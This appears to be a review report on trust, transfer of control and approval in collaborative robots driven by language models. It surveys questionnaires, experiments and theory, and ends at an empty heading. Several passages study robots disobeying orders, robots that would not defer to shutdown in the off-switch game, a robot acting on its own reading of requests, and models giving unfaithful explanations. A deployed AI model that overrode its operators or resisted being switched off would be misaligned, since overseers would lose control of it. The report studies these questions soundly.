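# Trust, transfer of control and explanation in collaborative robots driven by language models

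## Basic concepts: language-driven robots, trust and control

A collaborative robot is built to share a workspace or a task with a person. Factories have traditionally kept industrial robots behind fences, but a collaborative arm works at the same bench as an assembly worker and fetches tools or holds parts. People used to direct such machines with joysticks, touchscreens, programs or a short list of fixed spoken commands. In the early 2020s, researchers began connecting them to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so that a worker can make a request in ordinary words and the robot can answer, ask a question or suggest the next step. In this report, a language-driven robot is one whose dialogue, planning or movement comes from a language model or from a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a verbal instruction directly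 into robot movements.

A language-driven robot that misreads a sentence may swing a power tool towards the wrong person, whereas a chatbot that makes the same mistake only produces a bad paragraph. How much people should rely on such a robot, and who decides what it does at a given moment, are therefore questions of safety as well as psychology.

### From a spoken request to a movement

*Improved Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration with ChatGPT* (Ye, You and Du, 2023) describes RoboGPT, a robot arm with seven joints directed by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. RoboGPT uses four stages to handle requests such as a worker saying "pass me the driller" to mean a power drill.

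A speech recogniser first turns the sound into text. RoboGPT's recogniser wrote "jeweler" for "driller" and "school" for "screw". In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026), people solved a puzzle with a small social robot whose dialogue came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In 5 of the 29 sessions, more than 60% of the exchanges contained fragmented or unintelligible text, and no conversation developed. In the other 24 sessions, between a fifth and a quarter of exchanges still broke down on average. A person can step in at this stage by repeating the request, or by correcting the transcript if a screen displays it.

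The text then goes to the language model, along with a prompt that describes the task and gives examples of acceptable replies. The model outputs either a clarifying question for the worker or a command. GPT-3.5 correctly interpreted "jeweler" as "drill", presumably because a drill made sense in the assembly task and a jeweller did not. Such guesses are also a hazard, because the worker cannot tell a wrong one from a right one until the arm moves. Ye and colleagues found that the assistant sometimes acted on its own interpretation of an unclear request. It also worked from text alone, which seldom describes where objects are or whether the arm has just hit something. At this stage, the worker can intervene only by answering a clarifying question, if the model produces one.

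Next, a command decoder searches the model's reply for set word patterns and converts them into instructions for the robot. RoboGPT's decoder handles three basic functions: grab, move and drop. The drill request becomes a grab, a move towards the worker and a release, which the decoder passes on through ROS, a widely used software framework for linking the parts of a robot. Such a decoder can miss a command that the model has worded unusually, or issue one when a sentence only mentions an action. This is also a good point for a person to approve the plan, because it is still in words and the robot has not yet moved. Ye and colleagues recommend adding such an approval step before commands reach the robot.

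Finally, a camera module locates the drill and a motion controller moves the arm. RoboGPT uses impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a weight on a damped spring that pulls it towards its target:

external force = inertia × acceleration + damping × speed + stiffness × (actual position − target position)

The stiffer the arm, the less it gives way when somebody pushes it. While the robot is carrying out a task, the camera may pick out the wrong object, the gripper may slip, or a person's hand may be in the way. The person can then intervene physically by pushing the arm aside, pressing the stop button or taking over the controls.

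Small error rates add up along such a chain. If each of the four stages is right 95% of the time, errors are independent and no later stage repairs them, the whole request succeeds only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). The "jeweler" episode shows that assuming no repair is too pessimistic for speech errors, but a language model cannot correct a gripper that lets a drill slip.

A vision-language-action model combines most of these steps. It takes in the camera image and the instruction and outputs arm movements, updating them as the image changes, with no intermediate command that a worker could read and refuse. Some designs add a language model that writes out the subtasks in readable form, but the part that moves the arm remains opaque. The worker can still stop or correct the arm while it is moving, but can no longer approve the plan beforehand.

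A readable plan shows what the robot is about to do but not why the model chose it. Asking the model for its reasons may not help. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) warn in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* that language models can give convincing explanations that do not reflect their internal reasoning. A faithful explanation is one that states the real cause of an action.

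### Trust, reliance and calibration

In most research on collaborative robots, trust means a person's willingness to depend on the robot when something could go wrong. Reliance is what the person actually does, such as following the robot, checking its work, overriding it or ignoring it. The distinction comes from research on autopilots and industrial plants. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard review of that research, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It argues that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may therefore trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on. Similarly, a tired worker may take a tool from a robot without checking it, despite distrusting the robot.

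Calibrated trust matches how reliable the robot is at the task in hand. Overtrust is more trust than that reliability warrants, and distrust (often called undertrust) is less. Both errors cause problems. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

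A trust score alone is not enough to tell whether a person relies on a robot too much or too little. Suppose Ana and Ben each work beside a tool-fetching robot and each score 70 out of 100 on the same trust questionnaire. Neither checks the tool before using it. Ana's robot brings the right tool 95 times in 100, and Ben's only 60 times. A check takes 5 seconds and catches every mistake, while an unnoticed mistake wastes 60 seconds. Without checking, Ana loses an average of 0.05 × 60 = 3 seconds per request, less than the 5 seconds a check would take, so she is right to rely on her robot. Ben loses 0.40 × 60 = 24 seconds, so he is wrong to rely on his, even though his trust score is the same as Ana's.

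More generally, let *p* be the chance that the robot is right, *c* the time needed to check and *L* the time lost to an uncaught mistake. Skipping the check saves time on average only when (1 − *p*) × *L* < *c*. With the figures above, the robot must be right more than about 92% of the time. The decision depends on the stakes as well as the robot's reliability. If a wrong tool could ruin the workpiece and waste ten minutes, Ana's average loss would rise to 30 seconds per request and she ought to check too, even though her trust in the robot and its reliability are unchanged.

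Lee and See also require trust to be specific to a function, so that a person can trust one part of a machine and doubt another. This matters for robots that talk, because a robot may converse very well but grip objects poorly. In *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, a systematic review of 86 studies of language-driven robots, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) list overtrust among the field's main challenges, partly because human-like cues prompt social judgements that overestimate the system's reliability.

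### The questionnaires

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people after the task. Three trust scales and one workload scale recur in the literature.

| Scale | What the person rates | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trust Perception Scale-HRI (HRI stands for human-robot interaction) | How often the robot is, for example, dependable, acts consistently or follows directions; 40 items, or a short version of 14 | Percentage of the time, giving a score from 0 to 100 |
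| Trust in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration scale | The robot's motion and pick-up speed, safe co-operation, and the reliability of robot and gripper; 10 items | Degree of agreement with statements |
| Muir's trust questionnaire | Whether the system is predictable, does its job and will cope with future situations, plus overall trust | 1 (not at all) to 10 (completely) in a common version |
| NASA-TLX | Workload: mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and own performance | Weighted average of the six ratings |

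Heron and Lau, who used both robot scales, describe the Trust Perception Scale as a considered judgement of how the system performed, and the industrial scale as closer to what the person felt during the interaction, including unease at the way the robot moved. The HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue at George Mason University, scores each instrument against a list of good practices in scale design. Its entry *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) gives that scale 31% and notes that the founding paper never defines trust. The industrial scale gets 85% in the entry *A Scale to Evaluate Trust in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024). However, according to the database, the industrial scale's developers reported its internal consistency but no test of whether it measures what it should, while the Trust Perception Scale's developers reported such a test but not internal consistency.

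Some items also fit certain robots badly. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) objects to the human-like wording of parts of the Trust Perception Scale, such as whether the machine is "conscious" or can tell friend from foe. The industrial scale assumes a gripper, so *The Effect of Anthropomorphism on Trust in an Industrial Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), which used a robot without one, dropped four of the scale's ten items. Heron and Lau changed the scale further. Their nine-item version for a talking robot includes whether it "seemed to care about helping me", which is very different from rating its pick-up speed. Two studies can therefore report scores on nominally the same scale that are hardly comparable.

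Many studies measure trust without an established scale. Of the articles reviewed in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), 26.5% used questions that the researchers had written for their own study, while 20.6% used validated instruments. It is therefore much safer to compare two conditions within one experiment than absolute scores from different laboratories.

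NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s, appears beside the trust scales because people can trust a robot and still find it exhausting to work with. Low workload doesn't prove that the partnership is good, because the job will also feel easy to a person who has stopped checking the robot.

### Who is in control

A transfer of control occurs when deciding or moving passes from the robot to the person or back. Roboticists often use the word "handover" to mean passing an object from hand to hand, which need not involve a transfer of control. When a robot arm places a drill in a worker's palm, the robot still has control. If the worker seizes the arm and steers it around an obstacle, control passes to the worker even though the drill is still in the gripper. Shared control lies between full robot control and full human control,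 with the person's input and the robot's own plan jointly determining the movement.

Wang and colleagues sort language-driven robots into three levels of autonomy. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot directly, though a language model may translate broad commands into detailed movements. A semi-autonomous robot does part of the work itself, while a person approves its plans, corrects it or helps when it has difficulty. A fully autonomous robot carries out an instruction without direct human control. Of the 86 studies, 46 fall under full autonomy, 37 under semi-autonomy and 3 under teleoperation. Giving each study a single label suits a survey but hides shifts in control within a task. For example, a robot may fetch nine tools alone and need a person's help with the tenth.

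A transfer of control can be started by the person, the robot or a fixed rule. The person can say "stop" or grab the arm, but this works only if they notice the trouble in time. The robot can make a help request, which means it pauses and asks for information, approval or action. To do this, it needs a usable estimate of its own uncertainty, which a fluent language model does not automatically provide. A fixed rule might halt the arm whenever somebody enters a marked zone. Such a rule works even if neither the person nor the robot notices a problem, but it covers only the situations its designer foresaw. Real systems can combine all three, so a robot that never asks for help may still have a stop button and a safety zone.

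### How researchers study these robots

Participants may think a robot is intelligent when it is scripted or controlled by a person. A scripted robot plays prepared lines and movements. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden human operator chooses some or all of what the robot says or does while the participant believes the robot is acting alone. This method lets researchers test abilities that no robot yet has, and it prevents an unreliable model from disrupting the experiment. Heron and Lau object that it also removes the misheard words, delays and misread intentions that occur in real use. A hidden operator would probably have rescued their five failed sessions, but participants would then have been partly rating a person's comprehension.

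Wang and colleagues count 8 Wizard-of-Oz studies among their 86. Two of the eight are also labelled fully autonomous. One of these two switched from a hidden operator to a GPT model over the three years it followed people with dementia, so a study labelled autonomous may still have used a hidden operator at some point.

Most of the 86 papers in the review use laboratory experiments (58) and questionnaires (70), while only 17 deploy a robot in the field; a paper can use several methods. Only 7 concern industrial manufacturing, where collaborative arms have traditionally been used. Social conversation, the home, education and health care are each the subject of more papers. The review's list of evaluation measures has separate categories for usability, safety, perceived intelligence and workload, but not for trust.

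The review searched for papers from January 2021 to the start of August 2025, so newer systems are missing. Its search terms named language models and GPT versions, and could easily have missed studies of robots that run purely on a vision-language-action model. The review also excluded purely technical papers without users, so it shows how researchers study people with these robots but is a poor guide to how well the robots work.

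## Theory: when a robot should obey, ask or act alone

A robot given an uncertain instruction can go ahead, ask the person or do nothing. Theorists mostly treat this choice as a comparison of expected costs. Their results are theorems and computer simulations, usually without physical robots or human participants. They show what a robot ought to do under stated assumptions, but not whether real robots and people meet those assumptions.

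### Weighing a question against a mistake

A simple rule shows what the choice depends on. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. Let *p* be the chance that the robot errs if it acts alone, *q* the chance that it errs after asking, *L* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of interrupting the person. (In the earlier example about checking tools, *p* stood for the chance that the robot was right.) Acting alone costs *pL* on average, while asking costs *qL* + *c*. Asking therefore pays when

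(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose a robot has to choose a drill bit. It picks the wrong one 20% of the time when it acts alone and 5% of the time when it asks first. Reworking a wrong hole takes 100 seconds.

| Situation | Average cost of acting alone | Average cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker is free (*c* = 5) | 20 | 5 + 5 = 10 | Ask |
| The worker is in the middle of a delicate job (*c* = 20) | 20 | 5 + 20 = 25 | Act alone |
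| The worker is free but no better than the robot (*q* = 0.20, *c* = 5) | 20 | 20 + 5 = 25 | Act alone |

The question saves 15 seconds of expected rework in the first two cases, so it is worth asking if the interruption takes less time than that. In the third case it saves nothing, and higher stakes (a larger *L*) would not change this because *p* − *q* is zero. The robot would need a better-informed person or another sensor.

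*q* accounts for everything that can go wrong between the question and the action, including a misheard reply, so even an expert can be a poor source of help in a noisy room. Both *p* and *q* must be specific to the request, because a worker and a robot who each get a fifth of all requests wrong may get different ones wrong. If the robot struggles with worn labels and the worker does not, it is still worth asking the worker about a worn label. Estimating *p* for a single request is a separate technical problem, which methods such as conformal prediction try to solve.

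*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) applies a similar comparison to a simulated arm that has just failed at a task and must diagnose the cause. A correct repair carries a penalty of 1 unit, a wrong one adds 10, and a question adds 3. The simulated person gives a right answer 80% of the time, an unhelpful one 15% and a wrong one 5%. With these figures, the robot should ask whenever its own diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. This cut-off rises to 82% if the penalty for a question is 1 unit and falls to 24% if it is 6. At 10 units, the robot should never ask.

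Some mistakes are much worse than others, and a single *L* cannot represent this difference. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a program that checks each instruction to a language-driven robot and decides whether to execute it, ask about it or refuse it. The operator sets a loss for each kind of mistake. In the main settings, the loss is 1 for an unnecessary question, 5 for executing an ambiguous instruction and 20 for executing an unsafe one. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a loss of 2, because the person may insist and lead the robot to carry it out.

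Suppose a robot is given the instruction "Put a bolt in tray 1" in a work cell that stocks three types of bolt, and let *r* be the probability that the instruction is clear. If the only other possibility is that it is ambiguous, the expected loss is 5(1 − *r*) for executing and *r* for asking, so the robot should execute only when *r* is above 5/6, or about 83%. If the other possibility is that the instruction is unsafe, the expected losses are 20(1 − *r*) for executing and *r* + 2(1 − *r*) for asking, and the threshold rises to 18/19, or about 95%. The losses reflect the operator's priorities, so two factories could reasonably set different thresholds for the same robot.

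The burden of an interruption also varies. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that asks a question only when its uncertainty about the person's goal exceeds a threshold, which represents the burden of interrupting. The threshold is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, so the robot is less likely to ask several questions in a row.

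### Obeying a person who makes mistakes

Often the person has already given an order, and the robot has to decide whether to carry it out. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this as a repeated game. In each round, the person orders an action, and the robot then takes that action or a different one. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows what makes an outcome good, so the robot has to infer this from the orders.

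The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features. For a robot that fetches tools, the features might be speed, noise and the risk of scratching the part, and the weights are how much the worker cares about each. The person in the model is "noisily rational", which means that the probability of ordering an action is proportional to exp(value / β). When β is close to zero, the person always orders the best action, and when it is very large, the orders are random. In between, serious mistakes are rarer than trivial ones. With β at 2 and two tools to choose from, a worker asks for the better tool about 73% of the time if it is worth 2 points more, and about 95% if it is worth 6 points more.

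Milli and colleagues compare a blindly obedient robot, which always carries out the latest order, with one that estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that scores best under them. Estimating weights this way is called inverse reinforcement learning.

The ideal inferring robot does at least as well on average as an obedient one. At each step, it calculates the expected value of every available action, given all the orders so far, and takes the action with the highest value. The ordered action is one of those it compares, so its choice never has a lower expected value than obeying. If the person never errs, the two robots behave identically, because any set of weights that fits all the orders also ranks the latest order first. If the person does err, the mistakes average out as orders accumulate, and the estimated weights approach the true ones. Eventually the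 robot follows an order only when it is the best action available. Its eventual advantage over the obedient robot is larger when the person errs more often, but it also takes longer to learn from that person's orders.

Suppose a worker has asked for a torque wrench at the same bolt on nineteen assemblies, then asks for a hammer on the twentieth. An obedient robot brings the hammer, while one that infers what the worker wants may well bring the wrench, which is better if the worker misspoke. But perhaps the bolt has seized and the worker needs the hammer to free it. A robot whose model has no feature for seized bolts would treat this sensible order as a mistake.

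The theorem does not cover this second case, because it assumes that the robot's model can represent the worker's reasons. When Milli and colleagues removed relevant features from the robot's model in simulation, the robot became less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features had a much milder effect, making the robot more obedient than it needed to be but still better than a blindly obedient one. If the model is too simple, the robot may never follow some orders. For example, if it describes drills only by their speed, the fastest or the slowest always scores best, and no amount of evidence will make the robot fetch the middle one.

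Misjudging β, which describes how error-prone the person is, can be less harmful. A common method, maximum-likelihood estimation, picks the weights that make the observed orders most probable. With this method, a wrong β scales all the weights by the same factor, so the ranking of actions stays the same. The theoretically optimal robot, however, combines the orders with prior assumptions about the weights, so a wrong β makes it give the orders too much or too little influence.

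Milli and colleagues also propose a test for whether the robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation. After each order, it checks whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to take the ordered action. A maximum-likelihood robot with an adequate model should nearly always pass. If the robot often fails, its model is probably missing something and it should stay obedient. In the simulation, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

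Milli and colleagues proved that a robot can sometimes do better by disobeying, but they want robots to err on the side of obedience for now. They consider it almost certain that a robot's model of human preferences will be wrong, and warn that "the autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret". This seems right for a workshop. An obedient robot will carry out the worker's occasional mistaken orders, but the worker can often notice those mistakes. If the robot's model leaves out something the worker cares about, the robot can make the same unwanted correction every time the situation arises, even when the worker repeats the order.

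### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot that aims to serve a person has reason to let that person stop it. The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. The action's value to the person, *U*, may be negative, and switching off is worth zero. The robot has only a probability distribution over *U*.

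A perfectly rational person allows the action exactly when *U* is not negative. Waiting then keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones, so it is never worse than acting at once, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of a digital assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. Its estimate of *U* is spread evenly between −40 and 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If it asks, there is a 60% chance that the user approves, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

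For a person who sometimes errs, let π(*U*) be the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*. If the robot's estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting is the best choice when

σ² × E[π′(*U*)] > |μ| × Pr(*C*)

On the left, σ² measures the robot's uncertainty, and E[π′(*U*)] is the average slope of π, or how much more readily the person allows an action as its value rises. On the right, |μ| is the strength of the robot's view and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the person overrules it. A robot should defer when it is unsure and the person tends to allow good actions and stop bad ones. If the person presses the switch at random, the slope is zero and the robot gains nothing by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool.

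Making the robot doubt everything does not solve this problem. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. An underconfident robot achieves little, while an overconfident one is hard to correct. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that when communication has a cost, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. The simple cost rule gives the same result, since a robot that puts its chance of error at zero never asks.

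Misunderstood answers further weaken the case for deferring. Neth considers a more confident assistant, whose estimate of *U* is spread evenly between −10 and 90. For this assistant, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If more than about 1.2% of the user's answers are misleading, for example because the assistant hears "no" as "yes" or the reverse, booking without asking becomes the better choice. At 2%, the assistant would calculate that it should book even after hearing "no". By the same arithmetic, the less confident assistant in the first example should keep asking until about 31% of the answers are reversed.

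Spoken communication with robots is often unreliable enough for this to matter, as Heron and Lau's puzzle sessions showed. Most breakdowns in those sessions probably did not involve mistaking a "yes" for a "no", but an error rate of 1.2% is very hard to achieve. Neth concludes that whether the robot defers depends on its prior assumptions about what people want. Those assumptions are presumably as hard to specify correctly as the preferences themselves, which the game was meant to spare designers from specifying.

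### The authority to decide

A robot may have reason to ask a person even when it knows better. The arguments so far give it none, because they justify deference only by its better results. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on risks from advanced AI, gives a medical example. Dr Betty is confident that her patient Allan should have an anaesthetic to help him sleep. The law requires his consent, and she expects him to refuse. She must still ask him and accept his answer, even if she is sure he is making the wrong choice. Secretly adding the drug to his other medication would be wrong.

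The cost rule handles this case badly. If Betty errs less often than Allan, *p* − *q* is negative and asking only makes the expected result worse. A designer could add a penalty for overriding people, but a large enough expected benefit would outweigh it, whereas Allan's right to refuse does not depend on how much the drug would help. The rule also gives a robot a reason not to ask when it expects a badly informed person to refuse, although asking matters most in that case if the decision belongs to the person.

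A person's authority has limits, however. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* warns that an AI system running a city's electricity grid could cause many deaths if it let one person shut it down. Allan decides about his own body, but nobody has that authority over a city's power supply. Similarly, a worker can reasonably insist that a robot keep away from their hands or do a job in a slower way they prefer, but they cannot authorise it to swing a load over a colleague's head. Derner includes this idea in CATWAY by classing an instruction from an unauthorised person as unsafe.

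The two approaches can work together if designers first settle who makes which decisions. If a decision belongs to the worker, the robot should ask or obey regardless of its estimate of *p*. The cost rule can then apply to the many small choices that nobody has reserved, such as which of two identical clamps to fetch.

### Assumptions that fail in a workshop

The cost rule needs a realistic value of *p*, and current models may not provide one. Pathak and Krishna gave six open vision-language models the choice between acting and asking. One output 50% confidence on every failed grasp, and another output 100%. None changed how often it asked according to the cost of a question. The models were fairly small (7 to 16 billion parameters), and stronger ones may do better. Still, it is safer to base *p* on measurements of how often a robot is right at each task than on its stated confidence.

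People in a workshop also have other work to do, but the main results of the off-switch game require that giving feedback be no burden to the human, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study several software agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. One agent's question can hold up a more urgent one, so an agent cannot decide whether to ask from its own uncertainty alone. An agent that can continue with other work may do better to ask early. The same would apply to several robots sharing one supervisor.

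The original game further assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In a workshop, the robot may have force readings that the worker cannot feel, while the worker knows about a change to the order. Garber and colleagues show that a robot should then sometimes act without waiting, even when the person is perfectly rational. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files, and the code works on either the old or the new version of an operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code suits, and only the user knows which version the computer runs. The payoffs are as follows:

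| Computer runs | Code for old version | Code for new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of zero. If the assistant always waits, the user does best to allow the code only on the new version, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs the old code at once and waits only with the new code, the average rises to 1.75. Always waiting is no longer worse if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, because the user can then make every decision. A robot's question should therefore include what its sensors have detected, since a worker asked only "Shall I continue?" has to decide without information that only the robot has.

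Approval is also less informative when a worker overtrusts the robot and approves every proposal without looking. The slope of π in the off-switch game is then zero, so waiting for approval has no value even though a person is formally in charge. The models by Milli and by Hadfield-Menell also assume one person with fixed preferences, whereas a workshop may have an operator, a supervisor and a passer-by who want different things. Workers also probably make more mistakes when they are tired at the end of a shift than in the morning.

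The game assigns switching off a value of zero, but a robot arm that goes limp while holding a heavy panel can injure somebody. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* treats shutdown as a handoff, in which the system has to leave the situation in a state that a person can safely take over, with enough time to react. Even a robot that obeys "stop" immediately may have to lower its load or hold its position before it powers down.

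More fundamentally, the theorems describe machines that calculate the expected value of each option and choose the highest. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. The theorems therefore do not predict when a language-driven robot will defer. An engineer who wants the robot to follow a cost rule has to implement it outside the model, as Derner does with a separate program that checks each instruction before the robot moves.

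## Experiments comparing conversational robots with scripted ones

Asking a person for approval guards against a robot's mistakes only if the person can tell when to doubt the robot. Conversation could make this easier, because a worker can correct a robot that states what it has understood, or harder, if a fluent and friendly voice leads people to overestimate the robot. Several research teams have compared people's reactions to conversational robots and plainer ones. Most of these experiments are small, and they used language models for different jobs. Some models interpreted the worker's requests, while others worded the robot's instructions or only made small talk.

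### Free speech against fixed commands

Ye and colleagues ran an early comparison in 2023 with RoboGPT, their robot arm directed by GPT-3.5. Fifteen people fastened a plate to a workpiece with four screws and asked the arm for tools. They worked in virtual reality with a digital copy that mirrored a real arm's movements, so the arm could not hurt them. Each person did the job once with each of two versions, in random order. The fixed-command version responded only to exact phrases, such as "grab the ruler" and "move forward", and each phrase triggered one preset movement. With RoboGPT, people could word their requests as they liked, and the robot could ask what they meant.

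Participants trusted RoboGPT more than the scripted robot. With RoboGPT, they also found the work less mentally demanding, finished sooner and rated their own performance higher. All four differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). However, RoboGPT could be self-assertive, which is one reason for the approval step mentioned earlier.

The experiment cannot show that conversation caused the extra trust, because RoboGPT was also the better assistant, which would itself be a reason to trust it more. It remembered where people wanted their tools, and it could fetch and deliver an object in response to a single request. With fixed commands, people had to recall the right phrase and direct the arm one movement at a time. In interviews, participants attributed their higher trust to RoboGPT's "superior competence", and some thought that its memory had sped up the work. Participants could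 also tell immediately which robot was more advanced, and this may have influenced their ratings.

To isolate the effect of conversation, the researchers would have needed a non-conversational robot with the same memory and range of actions, perhaps operated by buttons. They would also have needed a record of reliance, such as how often people checked a tool or caught a misread request. Without that record, readers cannot tell whether the extra trust in RoboGPT was calibrated or excessive.

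### Two manners of speaking

Heron and Lau compared two versions of Misty II, a small mobile robot that talks. Both ran on the same Gemini model and managed the whole conversation without human help, so neither was scripted. They differed in their interaction policy, the rules for when and how the robot speaks. The neutral version answered questions, gave basic guidance and broke long silences with remarks such as "I'm ready for your next question." The responsive version also estimated people's moods from their words. When somebody seemed stuck or frustrated, it acknowledged the difficulty, encouraged them and offered to reason through the problem together.

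Each participant worked with one version of the robot on a two-part detective story. In the first part, they had five minutes to pick out a thief from 24 suspects by asking the robot yes-or-no questions. The robot had the answer, so they depended on it. They then had ten minutes to work out from computer logs where the stolen property was. The robot did not have the solution to this part and could only suggest ways of reading the logs.

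In the 24 sessions where the conversation worked, the responsive robot averaged 67 out of 100 on the industrial trust scale, and the neutral one averaged 39. On the Trust Perception Scale, the averages were 77 and 59. Puzzle accuracy was 0.66 with the responsive robot and 0.60 with the neutral one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47).

These figures leave out the five sessions in which speech recognition failed almost completely. Heron and Lau also estimated the effect on trust with a statistical model that adjusts for participants' earlier attitudes to robots and for whether English was their first language. Adding the failed sessions to this model reduced the estimated effect by about half.

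| Advantage of the responsive robot, in points out of 100 | Simple difference, 24 sessions | Model estimate, 24 sessions | Model estimate, all 29 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial trust scale | 28 | 15 (7 to 22) | 7 (−2 to 17) |
| Trust Perception Scale | 18 | 13 (3 to 22) | 7 (−2 to 16) |

Under the model, each range in brackets has a 95% probability of containing the true effect. With all 29 sessions included, both ranges extend below zero. A positive effect remains likely, but its size is very uncertain.

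The estimate from 24 sessions better shows the effect of a responsive manner when a person and a robot can understand each other. The estimate from all 29 sessions is more relevant to a factory manager, because a factory cannot exclude the workers its robot fails to understand.

Leaving out failed sessions can also bias the comparison, as Heron and Lau acknowledge, because the robot's manner may affect whether a session fails. They dropped 3 of the 13 neutral sessions and 2 of the 16 responsive ones. If encouragement kept some struggling participants talking, the remaining groups would no longer contain the same kinds of people.

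The assignment of people to robots was also not fully random. A computer program assigned people at random when they signed up, but some never came, and their replacements took the next free session. The groups had almost identical attitudes to robots beforehand, but 7 of the 13 people in the neutral group had experience with robots, compared with 4 of the 16 in the responsive group. A difference of this size can arise by chance, and accounting for experience did not improve the statistical model, but people who know robots may be harder to impress.

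A more serious difficulty is that the responsive robot was more helpful as well as warmer. Heron and Lau coded what the robot did in each exchange of the 24 working sessions:

| Share of exchanges in which the robot | Responsive | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| used words such as "we" or "let's" | 42% | 5% |
| encouraged the person | 36% | 0% |
| expressed empathy | 13% | 0% |
| reasoned aloud about the problem | 37% | 12% |
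| gave helpful guidance | 84% | 68% |
| gave misleading or incorrect guidance | 2% | 8% |

Better guidance reflects a robot's competence, whereas encouragement and empathy reflect its manner. In the suspect task, where people needed the robot, 9 of the 14 people using the responsive version identified the thief, compared with 3 of the 10 using the neutral one. This difference could be chance (p = 0.10), but it could also reflect a large practical benefit that 24 people were too few to confirm. The lack of a reliable difference in overall accuracy therefore does not show that the two robots were equally useful.

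Heron and Lau found that trust was higher in sessions where the robot expressed empathy more often, but had no clear link with overall accuracy. However, the neutral robot never expressed empathy, so the correlation with empathy partly reflects the difference between the two groups. A cleaner experiment would give both robots the same guidance and vary only the encouragement.

### When a script is good enough

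A language model adds less when the robot gives the instructions and the task is simple. In *Evaluating Efficiency and Engagement in Scripted and LLM-Enhanced Human-Robot Interactions*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2025) put a small humanoid robot called NAO on a robotic forklift to act as its driver. The NAO used speech, gestures and head movements to ask each of 15 people to pick up a box and place it on the forks. Everyone did this once with scripted instructions and once with instructions generated by GPT-4o-mini, in random order. The model used data from eye-tracking glasses about what the person was looking at.

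The median score on a version of the industrial trust scale was 44 with the language model and 42 with the script, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.32). Ratings of the robot's likeability, intelligence and safety were also nearly the same. The language model took about 2.5 seconds to respond and sometimes gave redundant instructions, while the script used short steps such as "On the forks". People looked almost exclusively at the NAO's upper body when the language model was instructing them. With the script, they looked around more during the instructions and concentrated better on the task, so extra engagement with a robot is a doubtful benefit if it draws a worker's eyes away from the load.

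Some of the same researchers then designed a less straightforward task, to give the language model an ambiguity to resolve. In *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (Rüppel, Rudenko and colleagues, 2025), the NAO told people to put a tool in a box and pointed towards two boxes, one behind the other, without specifying which one. People could ask or guess. The scripted robot answered questions by repeating its instruction, whereas GPT-4o-mini composed an answer from a description of the scene and of what the person was looking at.

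The comparison covers only the 21 of 29 participants who asked a question and got a reply. They rated their confidence in their own performance at 5.6 out of 7 with the language model and 4.4 with the script (p = 0.039). Usability ratings and eye-tracking measures did not differ significantly. The confidence ratings measure how participants felt about themselves, not their trust in the robot. The experiment accepted either box as correct, so it cannot show whether the extra confidence was justified. The result is also weak evidence because it was the only significant difference among several measures.

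RoboGPT had a much clearer advantage over its scripted counterpart than the conversational forklift did, probably because the fixed commands in the RoboGPT experiment restricted the person. Participants had to learn the robot's vocabulary and could not phrase a request any other way. The forklift's script restricted only the robot, and people had little trouble following its short instructions. A comparison between a language model and a script therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the script restricted the person or the robot.

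### Small talk with an industrial arm

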